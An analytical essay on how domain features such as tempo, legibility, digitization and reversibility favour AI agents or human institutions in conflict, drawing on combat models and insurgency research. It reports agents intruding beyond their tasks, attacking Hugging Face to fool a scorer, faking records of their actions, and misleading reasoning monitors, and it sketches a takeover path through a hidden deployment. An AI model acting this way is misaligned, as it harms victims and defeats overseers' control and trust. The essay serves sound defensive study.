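# Terrain and Advantage in Conflicts between AI Systems and Human Institutions

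## The question and its terms

In war, terrain is the ground on which two forces meet, and a hill, a swamp or a narrow pass can matter more than the size of either army. Conflicts between AI systems and human institutions also have terrain, which consists mostly of networks, records, rules and machinery. On September 1, 2026, AI agents working for a hostile operator broke into at least 11 organizations in 26 seconds, according to the security company GreyNoise's *AI orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG/MF* (2026). The same agents could not have replaced a failed water pump in any of those buildings, however long they had, because a person has to carry in the new pump and install it.

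An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as software, accounts or machines. A *human institution* is a lasting organization that acts through people, rules and offices, such as a bank, a hospital, a police force or a ministry. Which of the two is stronger depends on the *domain*, the field of activity in which they conflict. An agent that could drain a thousand online accounts overnight may be unable to evict one tenant, because an eviction requires a judge's order and a bailiff. A single verdict across all domains would hide this difference, which is what a defender most needs to know. *Terrain* here means the features of a domain that help one side and hinder the other, however strong either side is.

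### Lists of what AI does well

Most earlier writing on the subject lists the strengths of digital minds. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) sorts them into four groups: hardware (faster thinking, more memory), self-improvement (a program can rewrite its own code), cooperation (copies can share goals and skills), and human handicaps, such as biased reasoning. Nick Bostrom's 2014 list, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, has ten items. The first is speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, a difference of seven orders of magnitude.

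*Where AI Provides Value*, a 2025 essay on Schneier on Security by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders, is about jobs rather than conflict. It lists four advantages of AI: speed, scale (doing in millions of places what a person does in one), scope (doing more kinds of things than any one person) and sophistication (weighing more factors than a person can). These overlap heavily with Sotala's list, since copying produces scale. Sotala also includes self-modification and cooperation between copies, which matter more in conflict than in office work. The essay adds that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more scale generally means less sophistication.

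Every item on these lists describes the agent rather than the place where it has to act. A ten-million-fold advantage in switching speed does not make the pump arrive any sooner. Both texts do mention the surroundings briefly. Sotala notes that copies need hardware to run on, and that the time it takes to build computers could stall even runaway progress in computing. Schneier and Sanders advise looking for bottlenecks, because AI helps when speed or scale limits a task and adds little otherwise, which may be why so many people dislike customer-service chatbots. Bottlenecks depend on the task and its surroundings, so this advice is already part of a theory of terrain, but the theory still needs an account of which surroundings have which bottlenecks.

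### Six features of the ground

An AI agent's speed matters only relative to the institution's. An institution's *response time* is how long it takes to notice an action, decide how to respond and carry out the response. The *tempo ratio* is the response time divided by the time the agent needs to complete its action. If a bank's fraud desk needs two hours to spot and freeze a suspicious transfer, and an agent needs one minute to make it, the ratio is 120. Any ratio above one favors the agent, because it completes its action before the institution finishes responding.

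But the agent does not always control its own side of the ratio. A fraudster selling someone else's house has to wait for the land registry to record the sale, however fast the fraudster thinks. Wherever an action needs an institution's sign-off to take effect, the ratio can fall below one. A *circuit breaker* is designed to have a similar effect. It is a rule that automatically halts activity when it crosses a set limit, so that people have time to decide. For example, a bank card may be blocked automatically after a run of odd purchases. Some institutions are very slow. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) describes a typo in a 2017 US tax law that left bereaved military families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more. The typo was still law almost four years later, although everyone agreed that it was a mistake.

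*Legibility* is how far an outsider can read the state of a domain from records and data, without local or unwritten knowledge. A supermarket's stock is legible because a database records it, while a village shopkeeper's credit to customers is not legible if the shopkeeper just remembers who pays. High legibility tends to favor agents, because they can take in records faster than any newcomer can learn how a village works. Schneier expected AI to find loopholes first in finance, whose rules are "algorithmically tractable", and thought that ambiguity would protect sports, casinos and legislatures for some time. Part of that argument is now outdated, because it assumed that somebody must formalize the rules before a machine can exploit them, and language models now work directly from ambiguous text. Unwritten knowledge is a greater obstacle. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need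 Humans?*, a debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee points to the thousands of people in Taiwan's chip factories who know which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies have strong reasons to train AI on that knowledge, and that very capable systems could rediscover it by trial and error. If she is right, low legibility protects institutions only temporarily.

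*Digitization* is the share of consequential actions in a domain that an actor can take through software alone. It is separate from how easy the domain is to read, since weather is recorded in great detail but can't be controlled through software. Almost every step of booking a flight happens in software, while for a haircut only the appointment does. High digitization favors agents because it lets them take more of the actions that matter. An institution can limit the damage by keeping a *manual fallback*, the ability to run an essential service without the digital systems that normally run it. For example, a hospital has one if its staff can still work from paper charts.

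*Physical friction* is the delay, cost and breakdown that come with moving, making or repairing things. It limits the advantage of speed. Suppose the pump takes ten hours to repair, one to diagnose the fault and nine to fetch and fit the part. An agent that diagnoses instantly saves only one hour. The general rule is Amdahl's law, which Sotala quotes for computer processors. If a fraction *f* of a job runs *n* times faster, the whole job runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times faster. Here *f* is 0.1, so even instant diagnosis makes the repair only about 1.1 times faster. Robots might one day do the other nine hours of work, but Cotra, who is more optimistic about robots than the other debater, grants that humanoid models are "not very useful right now".

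Friction mostly favors institutions, which already have people on site. It hurts them when an AI agent can do damage through software but the repair is physical. For example, it can wreck a pump through the pump's digital controller in seconds, while the waterworks has to wait for a replacement part.

*Reversibility* is how fully and easily an institution can undo an action. A bank can refund a fraudulent card payment, but a clinic cannot make strangers forget a leaked medical file. High reversibility favors institutions because they can repair damage even when the tempo ratio leaves them no chance of preventing it. A single intrusion can include both reversible and irreversible actions. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, described a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of a security exercise, then deleted some of its records and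 downloaded user data in bulk. A company can restore deleted records from a good backup, but it cannot be sure of getting back every copy of downloaded data.

The last feature is the *ease of copying agents*. A help desk that wants ten more people has to hire and train them, while a firm running a chatbot can rent more computing power. That favors agents wherever a job splits into many separate pieces and hardware is available. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes the limits of human staffing in November 2026, when Greg Davison spent a weekend taking calls from companies under AI-enabled attack and found that the incident-response firms he rang for help were at capacity. Cheap copies also affect the *offense-defense balance*, which is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount spent on attack. If each extra attacker costs a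 few dollars of computing and each extra responder costs a salary, the balance tilts toward attack, unless the defender can automate too.

### Three kinds of conflict

How much of this terrain an agent has to cross without help depends on who started it. In a *directed attack*, hostile people choose the aim and agents do much of the work. Such attacks have happened repeatedly. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes a session log in which an agent, after a single human prompt, chose its own targets and looked for more promising ones when it got stuck. The agent was capable enough, but ordinary configuration hygiene stopped it, which is evidence that terrain matters.

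*Overreach* occurs when agents with a legitimate task exceed their instructions and intrude on somebody else's systems. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Each run involved one instance working alone, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. A much larger incident took place at OpenAI in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to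 learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The evaluation group METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The line between directed attack and overreach is blurry. The operator behind the September campaign gave the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, but GreyNoise found victims in some of those countries.

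*Autonomous conflict*, in which AI systems pursue shared aims of their own against institutions, remains hypothetical. The attack on Hugging Face came closest. Agents took assignments from a coordinating agent, some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained faked records of what the agent had done. But the agents' aim was a passing score on a test. Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a more alarming personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Measured against the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In the sequence she fears, agents set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, draw newer models into it and gradually gain control of the company's work. They take over governments and armies last, after these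 have grown dependent on the same systems. Nearly all of this sequence takes place on terrain that suits agents because it is digitized, fast and already full of hardware. The hard step of gaining physical power comes at the end, and she writes least about it.

A group of AI systems that meant to do without people altogether would have to meet a harder requirement, self-sufficiency. *Self-sufficient AI* means AI systems with enough control of mines, factories, power and robots to maintain and expand themselves without human labor. Cotra, who proposed this milestone, wrote in January 2026 that AI clearly did not yet have the capabilities for it.

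Most recorded conflicts are directed attacks, so they should be used with care as evidence about autonomous ones. A human attacker brings money, servers and a working identity. An agent acting on its own has to find these things, which can be difficult. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address, which required a phone number, which required money. It tried to use credentials for payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency, without success. It then found a free disposable email service and went on to publish a malicious software package that 15 systems installed.

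### What institutions bring

Institutions hold much of the terrain, and their legal authority reaches AI developers directly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, and that the company shut both off for every customer to be sure of complying. Companies and governments also control the buildings, electricity and chips on which agents run, and banks and courts can reverse many transactions. These powers work best against agents whose owner can be identified and located. If a copy is running on stolen computing power, there is no legal department to receive an order, and somebody has to find the machine before anyone can switch it off.

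Institutions have their own AI, so these conflicts rarely set AI against unaided people. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted detection first flagged the intrusion. The company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attackers had done. Legibility helped the defender here because the attackers had left records. Schneier expects such tools to favor defense in the long run, because software makers can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, but he warns of a dangerous transition while old, unpatchable code stays in use.

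Defensive AI has weaknesses that attackers' AI may not share. The Stack's *Hugging Face hacked* reported that safety limits in American models at first blocked Hugging Face's responders because the models could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the team used a Chinese model instead. An agent can also mislead the software that monitors it. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the incident as a simulation. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behavior reliably.

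It is still unclear how far an institution's own AI lowers the tempo ratio. Hugging Face says its AI cut the time needed to reconstruct the attack from days to hours. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of such incidents, points out that this figure has no comparable human baseline and that there is still no common measure for the tempo of attack and defense.

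## Formal models of speed, numbers and distance

Attacks are hard to compare without a common measure of tempo, but simple models can at least show which quantities are worth measuring. The oldest concerns numbers. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for two forces that wear each other down. He found that the value of an extra soldier depends on how many soldiers can fight at once. That number depends on the terrain, and it matters a great deal when one side can copy its soldiers.

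### Numbers

Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of units on two sides. On open ground every unit can engage, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are firing at it. If each unit of side A disables *a* enemies an hour, and each unit of side B disables *b*, then

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

Multiply the equation for *A* by *aA* and the equation for *B* by *bB*. Both right-hand sides become −*abAB*, so the left-hand sides are equal too, and integrating them gives

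*aA*² − *bB*² = constant.

Under Lanchester's *square law*, a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of its units times the square of their number. The difference between the two sides' strengths keeps its sign throughout the battle, so the stronger side still has units left when the other has none. If 100 units with effectiveness *a* face 200 with effectiveness *b*, the sides are equal when *a* × 100² = *b* × 200², which means each of the 100 must be four times as effective as an enemy unit. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows that at exactly four times, both forces dwindle toward zero together and neither wins, so the smaller force needs slightly more than that to win.

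If the same forces meet in a corridor so narrow that only one pair can fight at a time, the units waiting behind contribute nothing. Side A then loses units at the rate *b* and side B at the rate *a*, however many stand in line, and the quantity *aA* − *bB* stays constant. Under this *linear law*, the 100 need to be only twice as effective as the 200, which is half of what they needed outside the corridor.

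A commander can get a similar effect by splitting the enemy. In *Lanchester combat models* (2005), the mathematician Niall MacKay gives the example of one army with twice the numbers and another with three times the effectiveness. If all the units fight at once, the larger army wins, since its strength, measured as effectiveness times the square of numbers, is greater by four to three. If the smaller army can fight the two halves of the larger one in turn, it wins with nearly 60% of its units left.

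Biologists have tested this prediction about terrain under controlled conditions. In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (2023), Lymbery, Webber and Didham set large Australian meat ants against growing numbers of small Argentine ants. Fewer meat ants died in arenas with obstacles than in bare ones. Lymbery and colleagues also ran battles in a video game, which they describe in *Ant warfare* (2023). Nine strong knights could beat up to 50 weaker swordsmen on open ground, and up to 70 where water barriers funneled the swordsmen together.

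A fleet of copied agents facing exposed servers resembles an army fighting in the open field. Each copy can work on its own server without waiting for the others, and the rest continue while the security team shuts one down. Under the square law, doubling the number of copies increases the fleet's strength as much as making each copy four times as effective, and copying usually takes fewer resources.

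Requiring one person's approval limits an attacker's advantage in numbers, much as a corridor limits how many soldiers can fight at once. Suppose a bank releases large payments only after one officer has telephoned the customer. A thousand agents can prepare a thousand forged requests, but the officer still handles them one at a time. If the officer handles 50 requests a day and wrongly approves one forgery in 500, the bank loses about one payment every ten days even when every request is forged. Adding more agents only lengthens the queue, though this also delays genuine customers. The limit holds only if attackers have no other way to reach the money.

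The analogy with Lanchester's soldiers is limited because dead soldiers are lost permanently, whereas an operator can restart an agent with some computing power, and because a server does not return fire. Large groups also have to coordinate. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*, a study of animal conflicts, found that larger groups usually win, but that vervet monkey groups were less likely to win when they were spread over more ground. Its mathematical model shows that the effort of coordinating can cancel the advantage of numbers. Software agents exchange messages faster than monkeys do, so this effort may rise more slowly for them, but they still have to coordinate.

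Lanchester's laws also fit real battles poorly. Researchers usually measure the fit by R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect. For Iwo Jima in 1945, *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites an R² of 0.99 for the square law and 0.90 for the linear law, so even the laws' best-known success barely distinguishes between them. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) found that none of the basic laws fitted either battle particularly well or consistently fitted better than the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) rejected both the square and the linear law for the campaign as a whole. Lanchester meant his square law for air combat, but Horwood, MacKay and Price conclude from several air campaigns that it fails there too, and that attack and defense follow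 different patterns.

*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) recounts an analysis of Kursk that is more encouraging for a theory of terrain. The analysis split the battle into four phases, including the German attack on prepared defenses and the German withdrawal, and the fit of every basic law rose to about 0.8. But a model that used only the average losses in each phase, with no troop numbers, fit just as well, so knowing the circumstances of the fighting was as useful as counting the soldiers. Pincombe et al. also found that the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to how many German soldiers were in the battle. The laws are best used to indicate which side open or narrow ground favors, and are a poor guide to the size of the advantage.

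### Distance

Lanchester's equations do not include distance. The economist Kenneth Boulding added it in his 1962 book *Conflict and Defense*. His *loss-of-strength gradient* is the rate at which a country's usable power falls as it fights farther from home. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) describes his diagram, which places two countries on a line and shows the power of each as a slope that falls with distance from home. Each country is stronger on its own side of the point where the slopes cross.

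An invented example shows how much the slope matters. Two countries with strengths of 100 and 60 lie 100 miles apart, and each loses one unit of strength per mile. They are equal 70 miles from the stronger country, where each has 30 units left. If better transport halves the stronger country's loss per mile, the point where they are equal moves out to about 93 miles. At the original rate of loss, the stronger country would need a starting strength of about 147, almost half as much again, to reach that far.

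Boulding thought that aircraft and missiles were making the gradient less relevant. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that scholars who forget the gradient misjudge the relative power of states.

Software loses almost no strength over physical distance, because a command reaches another continent in a fraction of a second. A better measure of distance is the number of things an agent has to obtain before it can act, such as a password, access to the next network, a signature or a person to do physical work. Stolen credentials shorten this distance for an agent, much as forward bases shorten the distance an army has to cover. The disposable email service that Claude Mythos 5 found was also a shortcut by this measure.

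Defenders can lengthen this kind of distance, unlike geographic distance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists their ability to determine the digital terrain first among their advantages. For example, a company can move its payroll system farther from intruders by dividing its network into compartments. However, institutions also lose strength over distance, since a court order loses most of its force against copies of an AI system running on stolen servers abroad.

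Directed and autonomous attacks also start at different distances from the target. Without a human operator to cover the first part of the distance, an AI system starts farther away, unless it already runs inside the target organization, where it may start closer than any outsider.

### The response race

Speed needs a model of its own. Suppose an institution has *N* open targets, such as unpatched servers. Attacking agents take *r* of them per hour, and the institution needs *D* hours to notice and stop the attack. The agents keep going until somebody stops them or they run out of targets, so

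losses = min(*N*, *rD*).

Suppose there are *N* = 400 targets and the agents can take *r* = 60 per hour, both figures invented for illustration. An institution that responds in two hours loses 120 targets. One that responds in 24 hours loses all 400, because the agents could take 1,440 in that time. Spending heavily to cut the response time from 24 hours to seven would save no targets, because the agents could still take 420 in seven hours.

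The threshold is *N*/*r*, the time the agents need to take every target, which here is six hours and 40 minutes. Responding faster makes no difference if the response time stays above this threshold. An institution that cannot get below it has to either close targets before an attack begins or slow the attackers down. The table compares these options.

| Response time | 400 targets, 60 taken per hour | 100 targets, 60 taken per hour | 400 targets, 30 taken per hour |
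|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 120 lost | 100 lost | 60 lost |
| 7 hours | 400 lost | 100 lost | 210 lost |
| 24 hours | 400 lost | 100 lost | 400 lost |

For the seven-hour team, closing 300 targets saves 300, while halving the attackers' rate saves 190. For the two-hour team, closing 300 saves only 20, because most of those targets would have survived anyway. Slowing the attackers does nothing for the 24-hour team, but it makes the money spent on reaching seven hours worthwhile after all. Circuit breakers, limits on requests per minute and the bank's single approver all work this way, because they cap *r* regardless of how many copies are running.

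The formula also connects the tempo ratio to the number of targets. For a single agent that works through targets one at a time, the ratio is the number of actions it completes before the response arrives, which is 120 in the two-hour case. Ten copies working in parallel raise *r* to 600 and shorten the threshold to 40 minutes. At the pace of the September campaign, 11 organizations in 26 seconds, the agents would get through 400 targets in about 16 minutes, although nobody knows whether they could have kept up that pace.

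The formula makes several simplifications that matter in practice. It gives every target the same value, but attackers who can tell which targets are most valuable will take those early, so the last hours of a slow response matter even less. It counts a server as lost even if the owner can restore it from a backup by evening. It also starts timing the institution's response at the first intrusion. A patient AI system with aims of its own might take one target a week and avoid notice altogether, making *r* tiny and allowing *D* to run to years. The attacker's motive is not a term in the formula but does affect its inputs, and the attacks that have supplied figures so far were mostly fast and directed by people.

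### Spending and the offense-defense balance

In the response race, the number of targets is fixed and only one side looks for them. In practice, attackers and defenders both search for weak points, and AI makes searching easier for both. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that whether this helps attack or defense depends on the amount spent. A wall along half of a country's border is of little use, because an invader can walk around the end. If the country doubles its budget and closes the border, the wall becomes much more than twice as useful.

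Their model of software works in a similar way. A system contains *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds *x* of them and the defender finds *y*, each at random, and the defender repairs what it finds. On average the attacker is left with

*x*(*N* − *y*)/*N*

usable flaws, where neither *x* nor *y* can exceed *N*. Let there be ten flaws and equal effort on both sides. If each side finds two, the attacker keeps 1.6 on average. If each finds five, it keeps 2.5, which is the peak. At eight each it is back to 1.6, and at ten each it has nothing. Growing investment first helps the attacker, who finds things the defender has missed, and then helps the defender, who runs out of things to miss.

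Garfinkel and Dafoe name four conditions that together produce this pattern. A fully covered point must be safe from attack. The defender must be able to cover every point if it spends enough, but lower levels of spending must leave gaps the attacker can exploit. Finally, an attack must succeed if it breaches any one point and fail otherwise.

Missile defense probably breaks the second condition, because interceptors packed closely enough to stop every missile would get in each other's way. If each incoming missile meets one interceptor that works 80% of the time, on average two missiles out of ten get through, and 20 out of 100. Doubling both arsenals therefore doubles the damage, however large they become. Fraudulent phone calls to a help desk look more like missiles than like software flaws, because every call has some chance of working and the desk has no finite stock of weaknesses to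 repair. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave such social engineering for later study, but if the comparison is right, cheap AI on both sides would keep favoring attack in social engineering long after it had begun to favor defense in software.

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that automated searches for software flaws could help either attackers or defenders in the short run. More searching helps attackers at first, but if both sides use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to gain in the long run, provided that defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers introduce new ones.

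In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, who studies science and technology at Cornell University, argues that the balance depends more on organizations than on code, specifically on how well each side manages complex technology and what it is trying to achieve. A shorter version, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), attributes most apparent offensive advantage to attackers' simpler goals and defenders' poor management. Her main case is Stuxnet, the sabotage program that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. She estimates that it set Iran back by less than three months and probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. Much of the attackers' spending went to gathering intelligence, because the settings that kept the centrifuges running were largely in engineers' heads.

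Skilled labor made up most of the costs on both sides in Slayton's accounting. AI agents now supply part of that labor cheaply, so her cost comparison may no longer hold for breaking into networks. It holds better for learning what the engineers knew, which is a matter of legibility, and for the spies who had to collect that knowledge in person.

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense, nine that it favors defense and 48 propositions about its general character, then asked how AI would affect each. He identified 44 expected effects but reached no overall verdict, and he calls his judgments preliminary. Defenders can observe their own networks and prepare them in advance, while attackers choose when to strike and need only one success. Defense also involves more bureaucracy, and cyber operations run at network speed in individual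 engagements but more slowly at the strategic level. The offense-defense balance is also very hard to measure in money. Lohn notes that published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for national security policy, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) claim much more firmly that AI often favors offense, particularly in biology and critical infrastructure. A new pathogen spreads far faster than researchers can develop cures. Power and water companies may leave software unpatched for years or even decades because the machinery has to keep running or the software's maker has gone out of business. They contrast this with Google's Chrome browser, which can be more resilient because it receives frequent updates.

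That contrast largely reconciles them with Garfinkel and Dafoe, whose model assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. In a waterworks that cannot stop its pumps, *y* should count only the flaws that engineers have fixed. If AI helps each side find eight flaws in the earlier ten-flaw system, but the owner can repair only two, the attacker keeps 6.4 usable flaws on average, compared with 1.6 if the owner could repair all eight. AI tools that make flaws easier to find therefore favor defense where repair is quick and offense where it is slow, so they can make a browser safer while putting a power grid at greater risk.

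The claims of Hendrycks and his coauthors are harder to reconcile with Slayton's. They describe hackers who make thousands of digital thermostats switch on and off together until the surges burn out transformers that can take years to replace. Slayton argues that physical effects are expensive to achieve. Much depends on how precise the effect has to be. Stuxnet had to damage particular machines without anybody noticing, whereas an attacker who only wants a blackout can use cruder methods. Slayton's evidence is therefore less reassuring about vandalism than about covert sabotage, and she warns that a determined adversary may pay for an expensive attack anyway.

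In biology, the claim that offense has the advantage rests on self-replication. If infections double every three days, a response that comes three days late faces twice as many cases. But somebody has to make the pathogen first, and that work meets the same physical friction as any other. The argument is therefore stronger for human terrorists with AI advice than for AI systems on their own. Hendrycks and his coauthors imagine an AI working alone by hijacking humanoid robots, which they describe as rudimentary for now.

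### Disagreement about who would win

Even a side that expects to win a conflict may prefer a deal, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this idea to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, using a standard model from international relations. Two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, a share *d* of the pot is destroyed and the winner takes the rest. Side A wins with probability *p*, so it expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and side B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These amounts add up to 1 − *d*, so peace leaves an extra *d* for the two sides to share. If the odds are even and fighting would destroy a fifth of the pot, each side expects 0.4 from war, and both do better with any split that gives each more than 0.4.

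This works only if the two sides roughly agree about *p*. Suppose each side puts its own chance of winning at 65%. Each then expects 0.52 from war, and no division of the pot can give both sides that much. Commitment is another obstacle, since a side that expects to grow much stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain.

Goldstein gives many reasons to expect disagreement between AI systems and people. Test scores do not translate into odds of victory, and there have been no earlier wars between the two sides to learn from. They may also analyze evidence differently, and many people may assume that an AI could only be a docile tool. He mentions that AI would have an "unusual spread of strengths and weaknesses" compared with humans, but does not develop this point about terrain.

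Uneven terrain could make the disagreement worse, even between sides that know each other well. Suppose both agree that an AI system would win 90% of conflicts fought through networks and 10% of those fought over physical things. The AI expects to fight mostly on networks, gives them a weight of 70%, and puts its overall chance of winning at 66%. The institution expects to move the conflict to physical things, gives networks a weight of only 30%, and also puts its own chance at 66%. If war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each side expects about 0.53 of the pot from fighting, so no bargain can satisfy both, although they agree on the odds in each domain. This disagreement could not arise if the odds were the same everywhere, because the choice of terrain would not matter.

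Uneven terrain could also make a settlement more likely, for two reasons. If an AI depends on power stations it cannot run, and institutions depend on networks they cannot defend, war would do more damage to both. If fighting destroyed 30% of the pot instead of 20%, the same two optimists would each expect only 0.46 from fighting and could strike a deal. Uneven terrain also lets each side test its strength one domain at a time, in exercises and small incidents, which does less damage than finding out in a general conflict. However, each side learns less from small incidents if it draws lessons only from the domains where it did well.

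Goldstein's model covers only AI systems with their own goals and roughly human-level power, so it hardly applies to the conflicts on record. In a directed attack, any bargaining is with the human operator. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score on a test, which Hugging Face had no power to grant.

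## Military history of weaker forces and difficult terrain

States have fought guerrillas for centuries, usually with more soldiers and better weapons, and have often lost. These wars are the largest body of evidence on whether a side's usable strength depends on where it has to fight, an idea that Lanchester and Boulding put into equations.

### Rough ground and the outbreak of war

The political scientists Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, studied 161 countries between 1945 and 1999, a period with 127 civil wars. Most of the rebels fought as insurgents, in small, lightly armed bands with rural bases. These bands often had only a few hundred or a few thousand active fighters, and had to hide to survive, because an army that knew who and where they were could destroy them fairly easily. Fearon and Laitin therefore expected more civil wars in mountainous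 countries, and used a statistical model to separate the effect of mountains from those of income, population, political upheaval and other factors. An otherwise typical country about half covered by mountains had a 13.2% chance of a civil war starting within a decade, compared with 6.5% for a similar country without mountains.

Poverty affected the risk of civil war more than mountains did. A country near the bottom of the income range had an 18% chance of civil war, compared with 1% for one near the top. Fearon and Laitin think income matters mainly as a sign of how well a state's police and officials reach into the countryside. If so, an institution's strength partly determines how much the terrain protects its opponents, since roads and police posts make mountains harder to hide in.

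The measure of terrain was crude. It left out swamps and jungles and did not account for whether anyone lived or could find food in the mountains. Buhaug and Lujala (2005), in *Accounting for Scale*, raised a more basic objection. Most civil wars take place in a small part of a country, but researchers had relied almost entirely on national figures, so a country could count as mountainous while its rebels fought on a plain. They also judged the evidence on terrain weak and sensitive to sample and coding choices. Later work has used finer maps. Shaver, Carter and Shawa (2019), in *Terrain ruggedness and land cover*, published data for one-kilometer squares. Tollefsen and Buhaug (2015) matched local data on terrain, settlement and ethnic politics to conflicts in Africa after the Cold War, and found that both physical and social inaccessibility substantially raised the local risk of conflict.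 The evidence that terrain matters is therefore stronger in local data than in national figures.

Terrain can also influence a conflict long before it begins. Carter, Shaver and Wright (2019), in *Places to hide*, argue that rugged land helped distinct ethnic groups form and survive by limiting contact between communities and making repression harder. Governments were then more likely to exclude these groups from power. They estimate that this exclusion accounts for up to 40% of the effect of rugged terrain on civil war. This mechanism has no obvious counterpart in conflicts with AI agents, which get their aims from training and instructions rather than from generations of living in isolated communities.

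### Strategy and local knowledge

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) found that the weaker side won nearly 30% of unequal wars between 1800 and 1998, and won more often as time went on. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its armed forces by its population, then halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its other commitments. He counted a war as unequal if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

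He argues that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy aims at the enemy's ability to fight, usually by attacking its army, while an indirect one aims at its will to continue. Guerrilla warfare is indirect, and so is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly by attacking civilians. The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of those in which the approaches differed. Wars with differing approaches also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years compared with 2.7. He argues that delay favors the weak because leaders of the stronger side have promised a quick victory and the public at home loses patience.

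Guerrillas need a supportive population and a sanctuary, which can be physical, such as a forest, or political, such as a friendly state across the border. A determined enemy can sometimes remove a physical sanctuary. Between 1830 and 1859, Russia fought the Murids, Muslim tribes of the Caucasus who ambushed its columns in the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually felled so much of the forest that they could bring up heavy artillery and destroy the Murids' mountain strongholds.

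Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, and many colonial wars left no record of the forces or strategies used. His own figures also limit how much of the change in outcomes over time the choice of strategy can explain. The two sides used opposite approaches in 5.9% of cases in the early 19th century and 22.2% after 1950. If the weaker side's chance of winning each type of war had stayed the same, that shift would have raised its share of victories only from about 26% to 33%.

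The decline in states' success looks much steeper in *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009), which covers 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005. Great powers defeated 81% of the insurgents they faced before the First World War and only 40% afterward. Lyall and Wilson criticize both Arreguín-Toft and Fearon and Laitin for pooling different types of war, so they included only conflicts in which the rebels fought as guerrillas.

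Lyall and Wilson attribute the decline to mechanization. A 19th-century army took most of its food and fodder from nearby villages, often by force, so it had to learn who lived there, who had influence and who hated whom. A modern army brings fuel and spare parts from far away and travels in armored vehicles. It meets few villagers, so it struggles to tell rebels from everyone else, a problem Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation". In wars after 1917, the expected chance of victory was about half as high for the most mechanized quarter of armies as for the least mechanized quarter, although the estimated reduction ranges from 7% to 89%. States that used more than 25 helicopters won four of 32 wars, while those that did not won 41 of 103. That comparison may exaggerate the harm, because governments have more reason to send helicopters to wars that are already going badly.

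In Lyall and Wilson's data, the altitude of the conflict zone made no detectable difference to who won. This need not contradict Fearon and Laitin, who studied the outbreak of wars rather than their outcomes. Lyall and Wilson included only insurgencies with at least 1,000 battle deaths, which excluded rebels whom the army caught in the first month because they had nowhere to hide. Mountains may help rebels mostly at that early stage. A political sanctuary had a clearer effect. When rebels had both foreign aid and a refuge in a neighboring country, the state's expected chance of winning was 87% lower than when they had neither.

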